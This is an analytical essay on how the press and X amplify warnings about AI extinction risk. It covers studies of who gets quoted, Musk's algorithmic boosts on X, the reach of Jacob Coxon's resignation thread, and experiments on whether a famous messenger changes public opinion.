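The researchers interviewed British technology journalists, who gave mundane reasons for the concentration. One said that reporters stick with a source who seems plausible and speaks well, perhaps for too long. A tabloid reporter described taking quotations from other outlets' stories and rewriting the text around them. A specialist quoted in one article can therefore appear in several more without another interview.

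Coverage of these professors was at least as lopsided as coverage of executives is now, which is evidence against the idea that wealth explains why a few men dominate the news about AI. Deadlines and copying can apparently lead journalists to quote the same few people even when none of them are billionaires. The journalists are a fairly small group too. One American journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman collected from four outlets over 11 years.

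### Executives since ChatGPT

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of *The New York Times*'s AI coverage from January to March 2024. Commercial technology employed 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. Barakat's report on the full analysis, *Selective Perspectives*, named Musk and Altman as the individuals the newspaper frequently covered, and OpenAI and Google as the organisations it mentioned most. People from civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, made up 6 per cent of those quoted.

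Barakat also looked at how reporters introduced their sources. Some articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Articles often presented non-industry sources as sceptics, whatever they had said. This suggests that reporters treated closeness to the companies as a qualification in itself.

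The analysis covers one newspaper over three unusual months. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman at the end of February, which would have put both men in the news regardless of their views on AI or their wealth. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and openly criticises the industry's influence. She concludes that the industry's priorities influence the newspaper's reporting. The numbers are consistent with that, but they are also what one would expect if reporters were simply covering an industry that kept making news.

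CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and measurement, did a much larger count. Its *Hype, hope or harm?* covered 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. According to the results in CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, chief executives made up 43 per cent of the top commentators. Altman had 33 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27 per cent and Amodei 4 per cent.

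Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, updated CARMA's figures with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, this time from 45 markets.

| Share of coverage of AI leaders | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 27% | 30% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 4% | 17% |
| Jensen Huang, of the chip maker Nvidia | 13% | 10% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 9% | 4% |
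| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 5% | 3% |

The 2026 chart covers ten people, all chief executives, and their shares add up to exactly 100 per cent. Musk's 30 per cent is therefore his share of the attention those ten people received, and he probably doesn't appear in nearly a third of all AI stories. The figure can't be compared with the 12 per cent of British articles that mentioned him in 2018, and it doesn't show whether he gets more attention than Hinton, who isn't on the list.

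Amodei had been warning about AI for years, but in 2025 he received less than a third as much coverage as Huang. Sanchis attributes the jump in Amodei's coverage in 2026 to Anthropic's clashes with the American government over export controls and the military use of AI. That explanation fits what media researchers say about the news value of conflict, but several other things about Anthropic changed in the same months, and the count can't show which change caused the jump. Sanchis also says Amodei has become a "credible, independent voice" on the ethics of AI. This is CARMA's opinion, and a strange one, since Amodei's fortune consists mostly of shares in an AI company.

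Sanchis writes in the summary that chief executives made up almost half of commentators in the first half of 2026, but CARMA's chart puts them at 30 per cent, with other senior executives at 25 per cent, regulators at 22 and academics at 14. The two executive groups together make up 55 per cent, so "almost half" matches neither figure. It is also unclear whether chief executives' share really fell from 43 per cent the year before, because CARMA may have distinguished them from other executives differently in the two years.

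CARMA's clients are organisations that want to know how the press portrays them, and both studies offer them advice on public relations. This gives the company a reason to present executives' visibility as important, but no obvious reason to rank Musk above Altman. Outsiders also can't easily check the work, which is a greater concern. The report's list of study parameters includes the outlets, dates, markets and number of articles, but no measure of agreement between coders.

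The count also ends in June 2026, before Gates's long essay in August and before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for slower development in September. Those events could have changed the order considerably.

### How much of it is about extinction

To find out how often warnings appear, researchers have to code the content of the articles, because counts of names don't show what anyone said. Musk, for example, may be in the news because he predicted a catastrophe, merged two of his companies or insulted somebody.

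Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract says tenfold.)

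They used *frame semantics*, a method from linguistics in which a "frame" is a familiar type of situation with set roles, a narrower meaning than the word has in media research. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes the frame *Warning*, which has a speaker, a topic and a message. Software marked the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers compared how common each frame was before and after the release.

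The share of *Warning* frames rose up to threefold. Frames for making statements and positions of leadership also became more common, which the researchers take as a sign that experts, executives and politicians were playing a bigger part. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

Two people then coded 400 sentences about danger by hand, half from before the release and half from after it. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5. They agreed on more than 75 per cent of the sentences in each period, which is respectable, though chance can inflate a simple percentage like this. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or very broad threats also became about twice as common, reaching 28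 per cent of the sentences by one coder's count and 30.5 by the other's.

The researchers don't claim to have shown what caused this change in language. The famous warnings may have contributed, since the later period includes the pause letter of March 2023 and ended the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. But during the same period, millions of people were trying out a new product for themselves. The software also counted all warnings equally, so a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, one of the paper's examples, counts as much as a prediction of doom from Musk.

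The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues measured coverage of extinction risk more directly. The team collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that described harms. About half of the harm articles covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of them, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is less than 3 per cent of the whole collection. This category included extinction, loss of control and AI working against human interests.

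Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. The model made too many mistakes for a gap this small to be strong evidence of a difference. The low overall figure is more reliable, because the true share could be large only if the model had missed most of the existential stories, and it found at least 70 per cent of them in the test sample.

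*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined six countries more closely: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used seven broad categories of risk, and GPT-4o did far better with these, with an F1 score of 0.90. In the United States, 37.3 per cent of the articles on harms covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31.1 per cent covered malicious use and 20 per cent covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

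That last category covers both extinction and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Using broad categories made the coding more accurate but hid how many stories contained warnings of doom. The researchers recovered some of this detail by reading examples from the category. Right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that didn't work well enough. Two readers could therefore see the same number of stories about unsafe AI, and one could end up worried that the machines are too capable while the other worried that they aren't capable enough.

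The two studies cover the same period and draw on the same news database, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also rely mainly on free articles. In the six-country study, the team could retrieve the text of only 17.5 per cent of the articles it identified, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

CARMA's more recent figures support the same conclusion. Sanchis tracked 16 recurring stories about AI, and "AI as an existential threat" wasn't among the four most common in the first half of 2026. The most common was AI as a productivity miracle. Opportunities still outnumbered risks by about two to one.

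A billionaire's warning can get far more coverage than a specialist's and still be a small part of what people read about AI. The press publishes so many articles about AI that even a few per cent of them is a lot, but people who think it writes about little except killer robots are probably remembering the headlines that stood out.

### What the counts leave open

Newspapers often mention people to criticise them. Sanchis found that 11 per cent of the coverage of chief executives and AI concerned layoffs, and more than half of those articles were negative. She also notes that Musk was frequently at the centre of regulators' scrutiny of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Such stories raise his share of coverage, though they may well lower his standing. Barakat describes a *New York Times* article about a failed lawsuit by Musk's company X against an anti-hate research group, in which the reporter turned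 from the group's work to Musk's other lawsuits. In a tally of coverage, that article would count much the same as one presenting him as an authority on extinction.

Newspapers can quote people often and still report on them critically. Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen examined *The New York Times*, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. Their paper, *Less hype, more drama*, describes the coverage as more nuanced and critical than people had assumed.

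Wealth alone doesn't explain who gets coverage. Musk is far richer than Altman, but their shares in CARMA's count are almost equal. Amodei is also richer than Altman, by Forbes's estimates, and gets less coverage. Running a big company isn't enough either. Tim Cook of Apple and Andy Jassy of Amazon had about 2 per cent each in the first half of 2026.

Amodei's case shows how hard the causes are to separate. His wealth and his coverage both rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. But both depend on Anthropic, which was becoming more valuable and important over the same period and had also started a dispute with the American government.

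The Reuters Institute's researchers could put industry ties, citations and length of career into one statistical model. A similar model for billionaires would need many very rich people who don't run an AI company and many people who run one but aren't rich, and neither group is large. Gates is in the first group and isn't among CARMA's ten names, but all ten are chief executives, so CARMA may never have counted him.

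## Reach on social media and control of the platform

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. He can publish there without an editor, whereas newspaper editors decide how much space he gets, and he can also influence how many people see his posts. Gates, Altman and Amodei can post on X too, but they can't order its engineers to change how it ranks posts. Owning the platform could have helped Musk's later warnings spread, but it can't explain the fame of his early ones, which he gave at MIT in 2014 and to the state governors in 2017.

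### How a ranked feed works

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. X's ranked feed, "For you", adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and software sets the order separately for each user.

The software first collects a pool of candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to react to each one. Twitter's system made ten such predictions per post in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included whether the user would repost it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The software then multiplies each probability (p) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

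score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The first post ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. Filters then remove some posts, and other rules stop any one account from filling the feed.

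A platform's owner can interfere at every step. The crudest methods are to multiply one account's scores or exempt it from the filters. A subtler method is to give more weight to the kinds of reactions the owner's posts tend to get, which would help him without naming him in the code.

Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, but most researchers still study the feed from outside. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists six audits of the platform and notes that all of them measured what the feed contained without examining the software. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code itself. In the 2023 releases, the code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. A multiplier of 2 would raise the score of the second post above from 0.06 to 0.12, well past the first.

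Those boosts are either missing from the 2025 release or in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still uses an author's checkmark, but the release doesn't show how much weight the checkmark has or whether it raises or lowers the score. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes.

### The Super Bowl tweet

The most direct evidence that Musk used this power comes from February 2023. When he and President Biden tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles during the Super Bowl, Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's got just over 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on internal documents and people familiar with the events, reported that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers. His deputies told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people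 worked on it.

Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon the software was multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. His tweets also bypassed the usual filters and the rules against one account flooding the feed. The company later lowered the multiplier but didn't remove it.

The factor of 1,000 applied to the score of Musk's tweets, so it didn't increase his audience a thousandfold. Once a post is at the top of a feed, a higher score can't move it any further. His few tweets that Tuesday got around 43 million impressions, which Platformer placed at the high end of his recent average. Some engineers believed there had been a real fault, because his tweets had been showing up only about half as often as they should have. The engineers may therefore have been fixing a fault as well as trying to please Musk.

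Musk called the report "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" he blamed for it (Mollman, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*, 2023). He also said six months of his own likes and views showed the claim to be false, though he admitted to a brief bug (Engadget, *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, 2023).

Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting data from real feeds at the time. Between 11 and 27 February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The ranked feed raised Musk's visibility far more than any other account's. ADM+S's *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* describes separate data from Timothy Graham of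 Queensland University of Technology that also seemed to fit Platformer's report.

Neither data set shows why Musk ranked so high. A ranked feed will promote a very popular account even if nobody interferes, because the software favours posts that people are likely to react to. The volunteers were also younger than Twitter users in general, and 77 per cent of them leaned left. Platformer's sources remain the main evidence that anyone wrote special code to promote his posts.

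An owner can also make other people's accounts more visible. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the feeds that Milli's team had collected. They concluded that right-leaning accounts had gained visibility probably because they posted agitating material and got attention from Musk, and not necessarily because of their politics. Musk's account was the most central in the network they studied. The finding is a correlation, so he may partly have been responding to accounts that were already doing well.

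CSS Synosys' *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk's attention on X?* found a similar pattern in Germany. The follower count of Weidel, a leader of the far-right AfD, jumped around 20 December 2024, when Musk posted that only her party could save the country. Other German politicians' counts rose slowly and steadily.

### The jump of July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's posts from 1 January to 25 October with those of other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson's, Bernie Sanders's and Kamala Harris's.

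The researchers first looked for a break in the figures using a method called CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far each reading falls above or below the average, and the total changes direction when the underlying level changes. The break in Musk's engagement coincided with the endorsement. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison accounts' change from Musk's to remove the effect of anything that influenced all the accounts equally.

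| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, also puts Musk's gain at about 6.4 million extra views per post. The percentages are more informative, because Musk already had far more views than the other accounts. If every account's views had doubled, his would have risen by millions more than anyone else's without any favouritism. His views grew to 2.38 times their old level and the others' to 1.57 times, so he gained roughly 50 per cent relative to them.

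It is unclear whether X caused the break. It came on the weekend of an assassination attempt, when Musk, the richest man in the world, had just joined the campaign, so people had plenty of other reasons to look at his account. If X had pushed his posts at people who didn't want them, his views would probably have grown faster than his likes, but they grew more slowly. However, the gap between likes and views widened even more for the other accounts, so this rough check doesn't rule out that X boosted his posts.

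Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes the report's abstract, which describes a shift that affected every account examined. That suggests a platform-wide change, a surge of interest in politics, or both. Graham and Andrejevic released the report before peer review and said they couldn't know for sure without access to X's systems. X had restricted researchers' access to data, so the two may have missed some posts. X did not reply to a request for comment before their article's deadline.

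In a simpler test that October, journalists at Fortune (2024) set up new accounts and found Musk's posts in the feeds, even after they had clicked "not interested in Elon Musk" on one account. The test was informal, but it shows that Musk's posts can reach users who have asked not to see them.

### Experiments on the feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, apparently because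 people kept following the conservative activists they had followed while on the ranked feed.

The experiment predates Musk's endorsement of Trump, and it doesn't show that he ordered the feed's rightward tilt. Before he bought Twitter, the company's own researchers had found that its ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) said that X has kept changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today.

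These studies are about politics, and none separated Musk's warnings about AI or birth rates from his jokes and campaign posts. Some of the findings could still apply to warnings. In Milli and colleagues' audit, tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anxiety (by 0.23 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47) than those in the chronological feed. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a more recent study in which X's feed also favoured enraging posts. A frightening warning may therefore do well in a ranked feed, whoever wrote it. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional media, which could reduce the reach of newspaper reports about a warning.

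### Reach without ownership

Jacob Coxon had no control over X's feed when he announced his resignation from Anthropic there on 8 September 2026. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) reported that he had been active on X only since January and had asked about ten people to share his thread. Its opening post had 169 million views by the morning of 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Musk's February 2023 meme about his own ubiquity, posted while the reported boost was still in place, got 118.4 million by Platformer's count. An unknown researcher can therefore get more views than the platform's owner at least once, though Musk can reach tens of millions whenever he likes.

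Coxon told CNN that he and a friend had revised the thread several times before he posted it. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, paddo reports, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher with 50,000 followers, shared the thread within ten minutes. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, quoted one of the posts in agreement, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows his reply with 40.2 million views. The billionaire investor Bill Ackman also quoted the thread, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*. So a person without a fortune can reach a large audience with help from people who have followers, a title or a lot of money.

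Insiders had resigned with similar warnings before and got far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues publicly confirming his account. Lichtenberg thinks that growing anger about data centres had made the audience receptive, and that people may then have copied one another's reactions. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer could test them. Musk runs a competitor to the two companies Coxon criticised, so he had some reason to welcome the thread, but none of these sources reports that X promoted it.

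### What a view is worth

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it. Someone who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone counts twice. X doesn't publish how many times each person saw Coxon's opening post on average, or what share of them stopped to read it. Under the made-up assumptions that each person saw it three times and one in four read it, its 169 million views would mean about 56 million people and 14 million readers. X also produces the counts itself, its owner cares a great deal about them, and Platformer wrote that there were good reasons to doubt their accuracy.

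News reports often treated views as people. Kleine Zeitung wrote that 171 million people had read the message, and Lichtenberg referred to more than 100 million "accounts". Some reports also gave the count for the wrong post. Coxon's line about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was in the third post of the thread, which had 24.1 million views about two days after he wrote it, according to Zeteo. The opening post, which accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", already had more than 100 million. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* attributed over 125 million views to the line about killing everyone. On X, at least, the explicit extinction warning was probably displayed about a fifth as often as that article implies.

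Unlike a view, a like requires a deliberate action. The opening post had 790,000 likes, or one for every 214 views. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* gives 33 million views and 53,000 likes, or one like for about every 620 views, for a long article about AI and jobs by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. Many people read things without liking them, so these ratios don't show how many readers there were, but they suggest that a view of one post can indicate less engagement than a view of another.

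### Whether the attention lasts

View counts are also a poor guide to how long interest lasts, because a running total can level off but never fall. The opening post of Coxon's thread passed 90 million views within 24 hours and had more than 125 million around 10 September, 169 million on the 13th, and 171 million when Kleine Zeitung looked. More than half of those views came on the first day, and growth had nearly stopped within about a week.

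Google searches and Wikipedia page views can show interest fading. Google Trends sets the busiest moment in a chosen period to 100 and scales the rest to match, so it shows how interest rises and falls but not the number of searches. Wikipedia publishes actual daily page views. Both measures are better evidence of active interest than views of a post in a feed, because people choose to search for a topic or open an article.

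To measure how a warning affects page views, a researcher needs the usual level from the weeks before it. Suppose an article on the risks of AI normally gets 2,000 views a day, jumps to 40,000 after a warning and settles at 2,500 a month later. The peak was 20 times the usual level, but the lasting gain was 25 per cent.

The choice of search term also matters. Musk's name is nearly useless because people look him up for many other reasons. A general term such as "AI extinction" is closer to the subject. In Coxon's case, however, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development four days after the thread, so either could have caused a rise that lasted into October. Searches for "Jacob Coxon" would separate the two events better, but they would measure curiosity about him more than concern about AI.

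## Whether famous warnings change minds

View counts on X measure how often a warning appeared on a screen, but not what people thought after seeing it. Researchers have to ask people what they thought, then work out whether the warning or the person giving it changed their minds. The *messenger effect* is the effect of who gives the warning when the wording stays the same. Much of the evidence on warnings about AI doesn't separate this from the effect of the warning itself.

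### Separating the speaker from the message

In the cleanest test, researchers write one warning and randomly assign which name each participant sees attached to it. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, so any sizeable difference in their answers must come from the name. A good design also includes one group that reads the warning with no name and another that reads nothing.

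Suppose researchers ran this test with Musk on a sample that was half Republican and half Democrat, then asked participants whether the government should regulate AI more tightly. The figures below are invented.

| Share who want tighter regulation | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Read the warning, no name | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| Read the warning, "by Elon Musk" | 54% | 62% | 58% |

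The warning raises support by 8 points. Adding Musk's name doesn't change overall support, because it raises support by 6 points among Republicans and lowers it by 6 among Democrats. Without the middle group, which read the warning without his name, the researchers would have attributed the text's 8-point effect to Musk. If they had reported only the overall results in the last column, they would have missed the opposite effects of his name on the two parties.

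Messenger effects are often small, so studies need large samples to detect them. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, a study needs roughly 400 participants for each name it tests to reliably detect a 10-point difference, and about 4,400 to detect a 3-point one.

Some studies randomly assign people different texts to read but do not vary the writer's name separately. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI specialists each read one of four passages: Stuart Russell on the fear that AI will not share human aims, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on a vivid near future, or a *Wired* article that avoided existential risk. If Russell's readers were more worried afterwards than Joy's, the cause could be his reputation, his argument or his prose.

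Even a perfect experiment would miss part of fame's effect, because researchers pay participants to read the text. Outside the experiment, a famous name may matter mostly because it gets people to read the warning at all.

### Executives, scientists and journalists

The best-known experiment of this kind is about gay rights. In 2015 Indiana passed a religious freedom law that critics said would let businesses turn away gay customers, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, attacked such laws in *The Washington Post*. Toffel and Chatterji (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, used the episode to test whether an executive can change public opinion.

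Researchers asked nearly 3,400 Americans whether they supported the law. Some were asked only that question. Others first read that some people worried the law would allow discrimination, a worry attributed to Cook, the head of an Indiana company, the mayor of Indianapolis or nobody in particular. About half of those asked only the question supported the law, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read about the worry, according to the World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016). Attributing the worry to Cook made no difference to the level of support.

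The two professors concluded that a chief executive can sway public opinion. His statement did so compared with no statement, but the same sentence had about the same effect when it wasn't attributed to him. A modest messenger effect is still possible. If the five groups were equal in size, each had around 680 people, enough to detect a difference of 7 or 8 points but not one of 3.

In a second experiment, with 2,176 people, those who read about Cook's stand on the law were more likely to say they would buy Apple products, especially if they supported same-sex marriage. A public statement can therefore benefit the speaker's company even when his name does not help the cause. The two researchers who ran the experiment also found that executives' support for action on climate change had no effect on opinion (Poliquin and Hou, 2023, *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*).

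In the spring of 2023, Poliquin and Hou ran an experiment on 514 elected officials who set policy in American counties, townships and municipalities. Half of them read that the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of more than 100 large companies, wanted a national register of police misconduct and stricter rules for police raids without warning. These officials supported the measures no more than the others did. The researchers calculated that the sample was large enough to detect even a small effect.

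No group read the same proposals from a different source, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the messenger. The statement also came from a lobby group instead of a famous individual, and concerned a subject on which executives have no special knowledge. Amodei talking about AI might be more persuasive than the head of Walmart talking about police raids. In the other half of the study, officials were much less willing to meet a chief executive, or to support his company's move to their area, if he had taken positions that local people disliked.

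The nearest experiment about AI is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed 2,142 Americans a short text on how AI helps or harms the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

| Change in rating against the control group | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
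|---|---|---|
| Text on benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Text on harms | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text moved people by 20 to 30 points, while its source moved them by about two at most. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with that many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance. An earlier study of home heating, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, also found that the content of a message mattered but the messenger didn't.

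The comparison was a weak test, though. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither source was a person whom participants already loved or hated.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment from April 2026 in which 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about one of two types of AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants then rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI. The published description covers the design and the data but not the findings. With 12 groups of about 53 people each, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between groups.

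No published trial appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about existential risk when it carries a billionaire's name and when it carries someone else's. Any claim that Musk's or Gates's name makes the public take extinction more or less seriously is therefore a guess.

Such a trial would be easy to run without deceiving anyone, because Gates, Altman, Hinton and Bengio all signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. Researchers could show every participant that sentence and vary only which signatory they mention. They couldn't use Musk, who wasn't among the signatories when the statement came out. They would need to record party allegiance, for the reason in the first table, and repeat the questions a month later. Many participants would already know what these men think of AI, so the trial would measure the effect of one more reminder rather than the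 full effect of their fame.

### Before and after a warning

A simpler method is to question people before and after showing them a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, did this in April 2023 with 350 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It showed each of seven news items to 50 of them.

Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, gave a probability of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10. Awareness of AI as a possible cause, the estimated probability of extinction and concern about AI all rose for every item. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52 per cent of its audience, the highest share. The figure was 48 per cent each for items from CNBC and CNN and for an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks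 superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. It was about 30 per cent for two Fox News items. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80 per cent of the participants who saw the four leading items had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two Fox items. It added that the CNBC, CNN and *Time* items featured well-known people or professors, which might have helped. But the items differed in argument, length and format as well as in outlet and speaker, so nobody can tell which of these differences made some more persuasive.

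The samples are also too small to rank the items. With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the 4-point gap between *The Economist* and CNN could easily be chance. The smallest average rise in the extinction estimate, about 4 points, came from a Fox article and from a *Time* article that the Observatory's director had co-written. The Observatory published that result, which at least suggests it wasn't hiding unwelcome ones.

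The bigger weakness is that the study had no control group that read something unrelated and answered the same questions twice. People who list possible causes of extinction, read an article about AI and then get the same question again can see what the researchers are interested in, and some will add AI to please them. The second round of questions came straight after the reading, so the study shows that people had taken in the message, but not that they kept worrying about it. The Observatory itself called for studies that follow people over time.

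Before the reading, about 6.9 per cent of participants in December 2022 and 12.3 per cent in April 2023 named AI, unprompted, among their three causes of extinction. That is a rise of 78 per cent, not the 178 per cent the Observatory reports. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT became famous and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The increase is consistent with agenda-setting, but the samples were small and the figures can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

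Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same method at Harvard in March 2026. They surveyed attendees before and after a talk and two-sided discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 per cent for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development, and 96 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

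People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical, and one of the book's authors was surveying his own audience. The differences within the audience are more useful. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. If that holds more widely, a famous warning should have most effect on people hearing the argument for the first time, and each repetition should reach fewer such people.

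### Worry without action

People can believe a warning and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened with warnings about extinction. They accept that the danger is real and want public pressure for regulation, but think that talking about extinction is a poor way to create it.

In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each participant therefore saw a given message three or four times, against different rivals. A simple way to score the answers is

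score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least) ÷ times shown

If people saw a message 100 times and chose it as most compelling 30 times and as least compelling 20 times, it would score 0.10. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Those about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

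This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much effect each one has. The extinction messages might have made some people more willing to sign a petition and still have come last, if the messages about jobs worked better. Nobody in the test signed anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one oddly worded message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health category.

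Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test doesn't examine any of these explanations. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward exception to the first, because the same paper cites it as a success in rousing the public. The researchers reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. That sounds right, but it suggests that the obstacle is the lack of a concrete example more than the fear of death.

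Google searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Those reports apparently did more to raise interest in regulation than the signatures of several billionaires.

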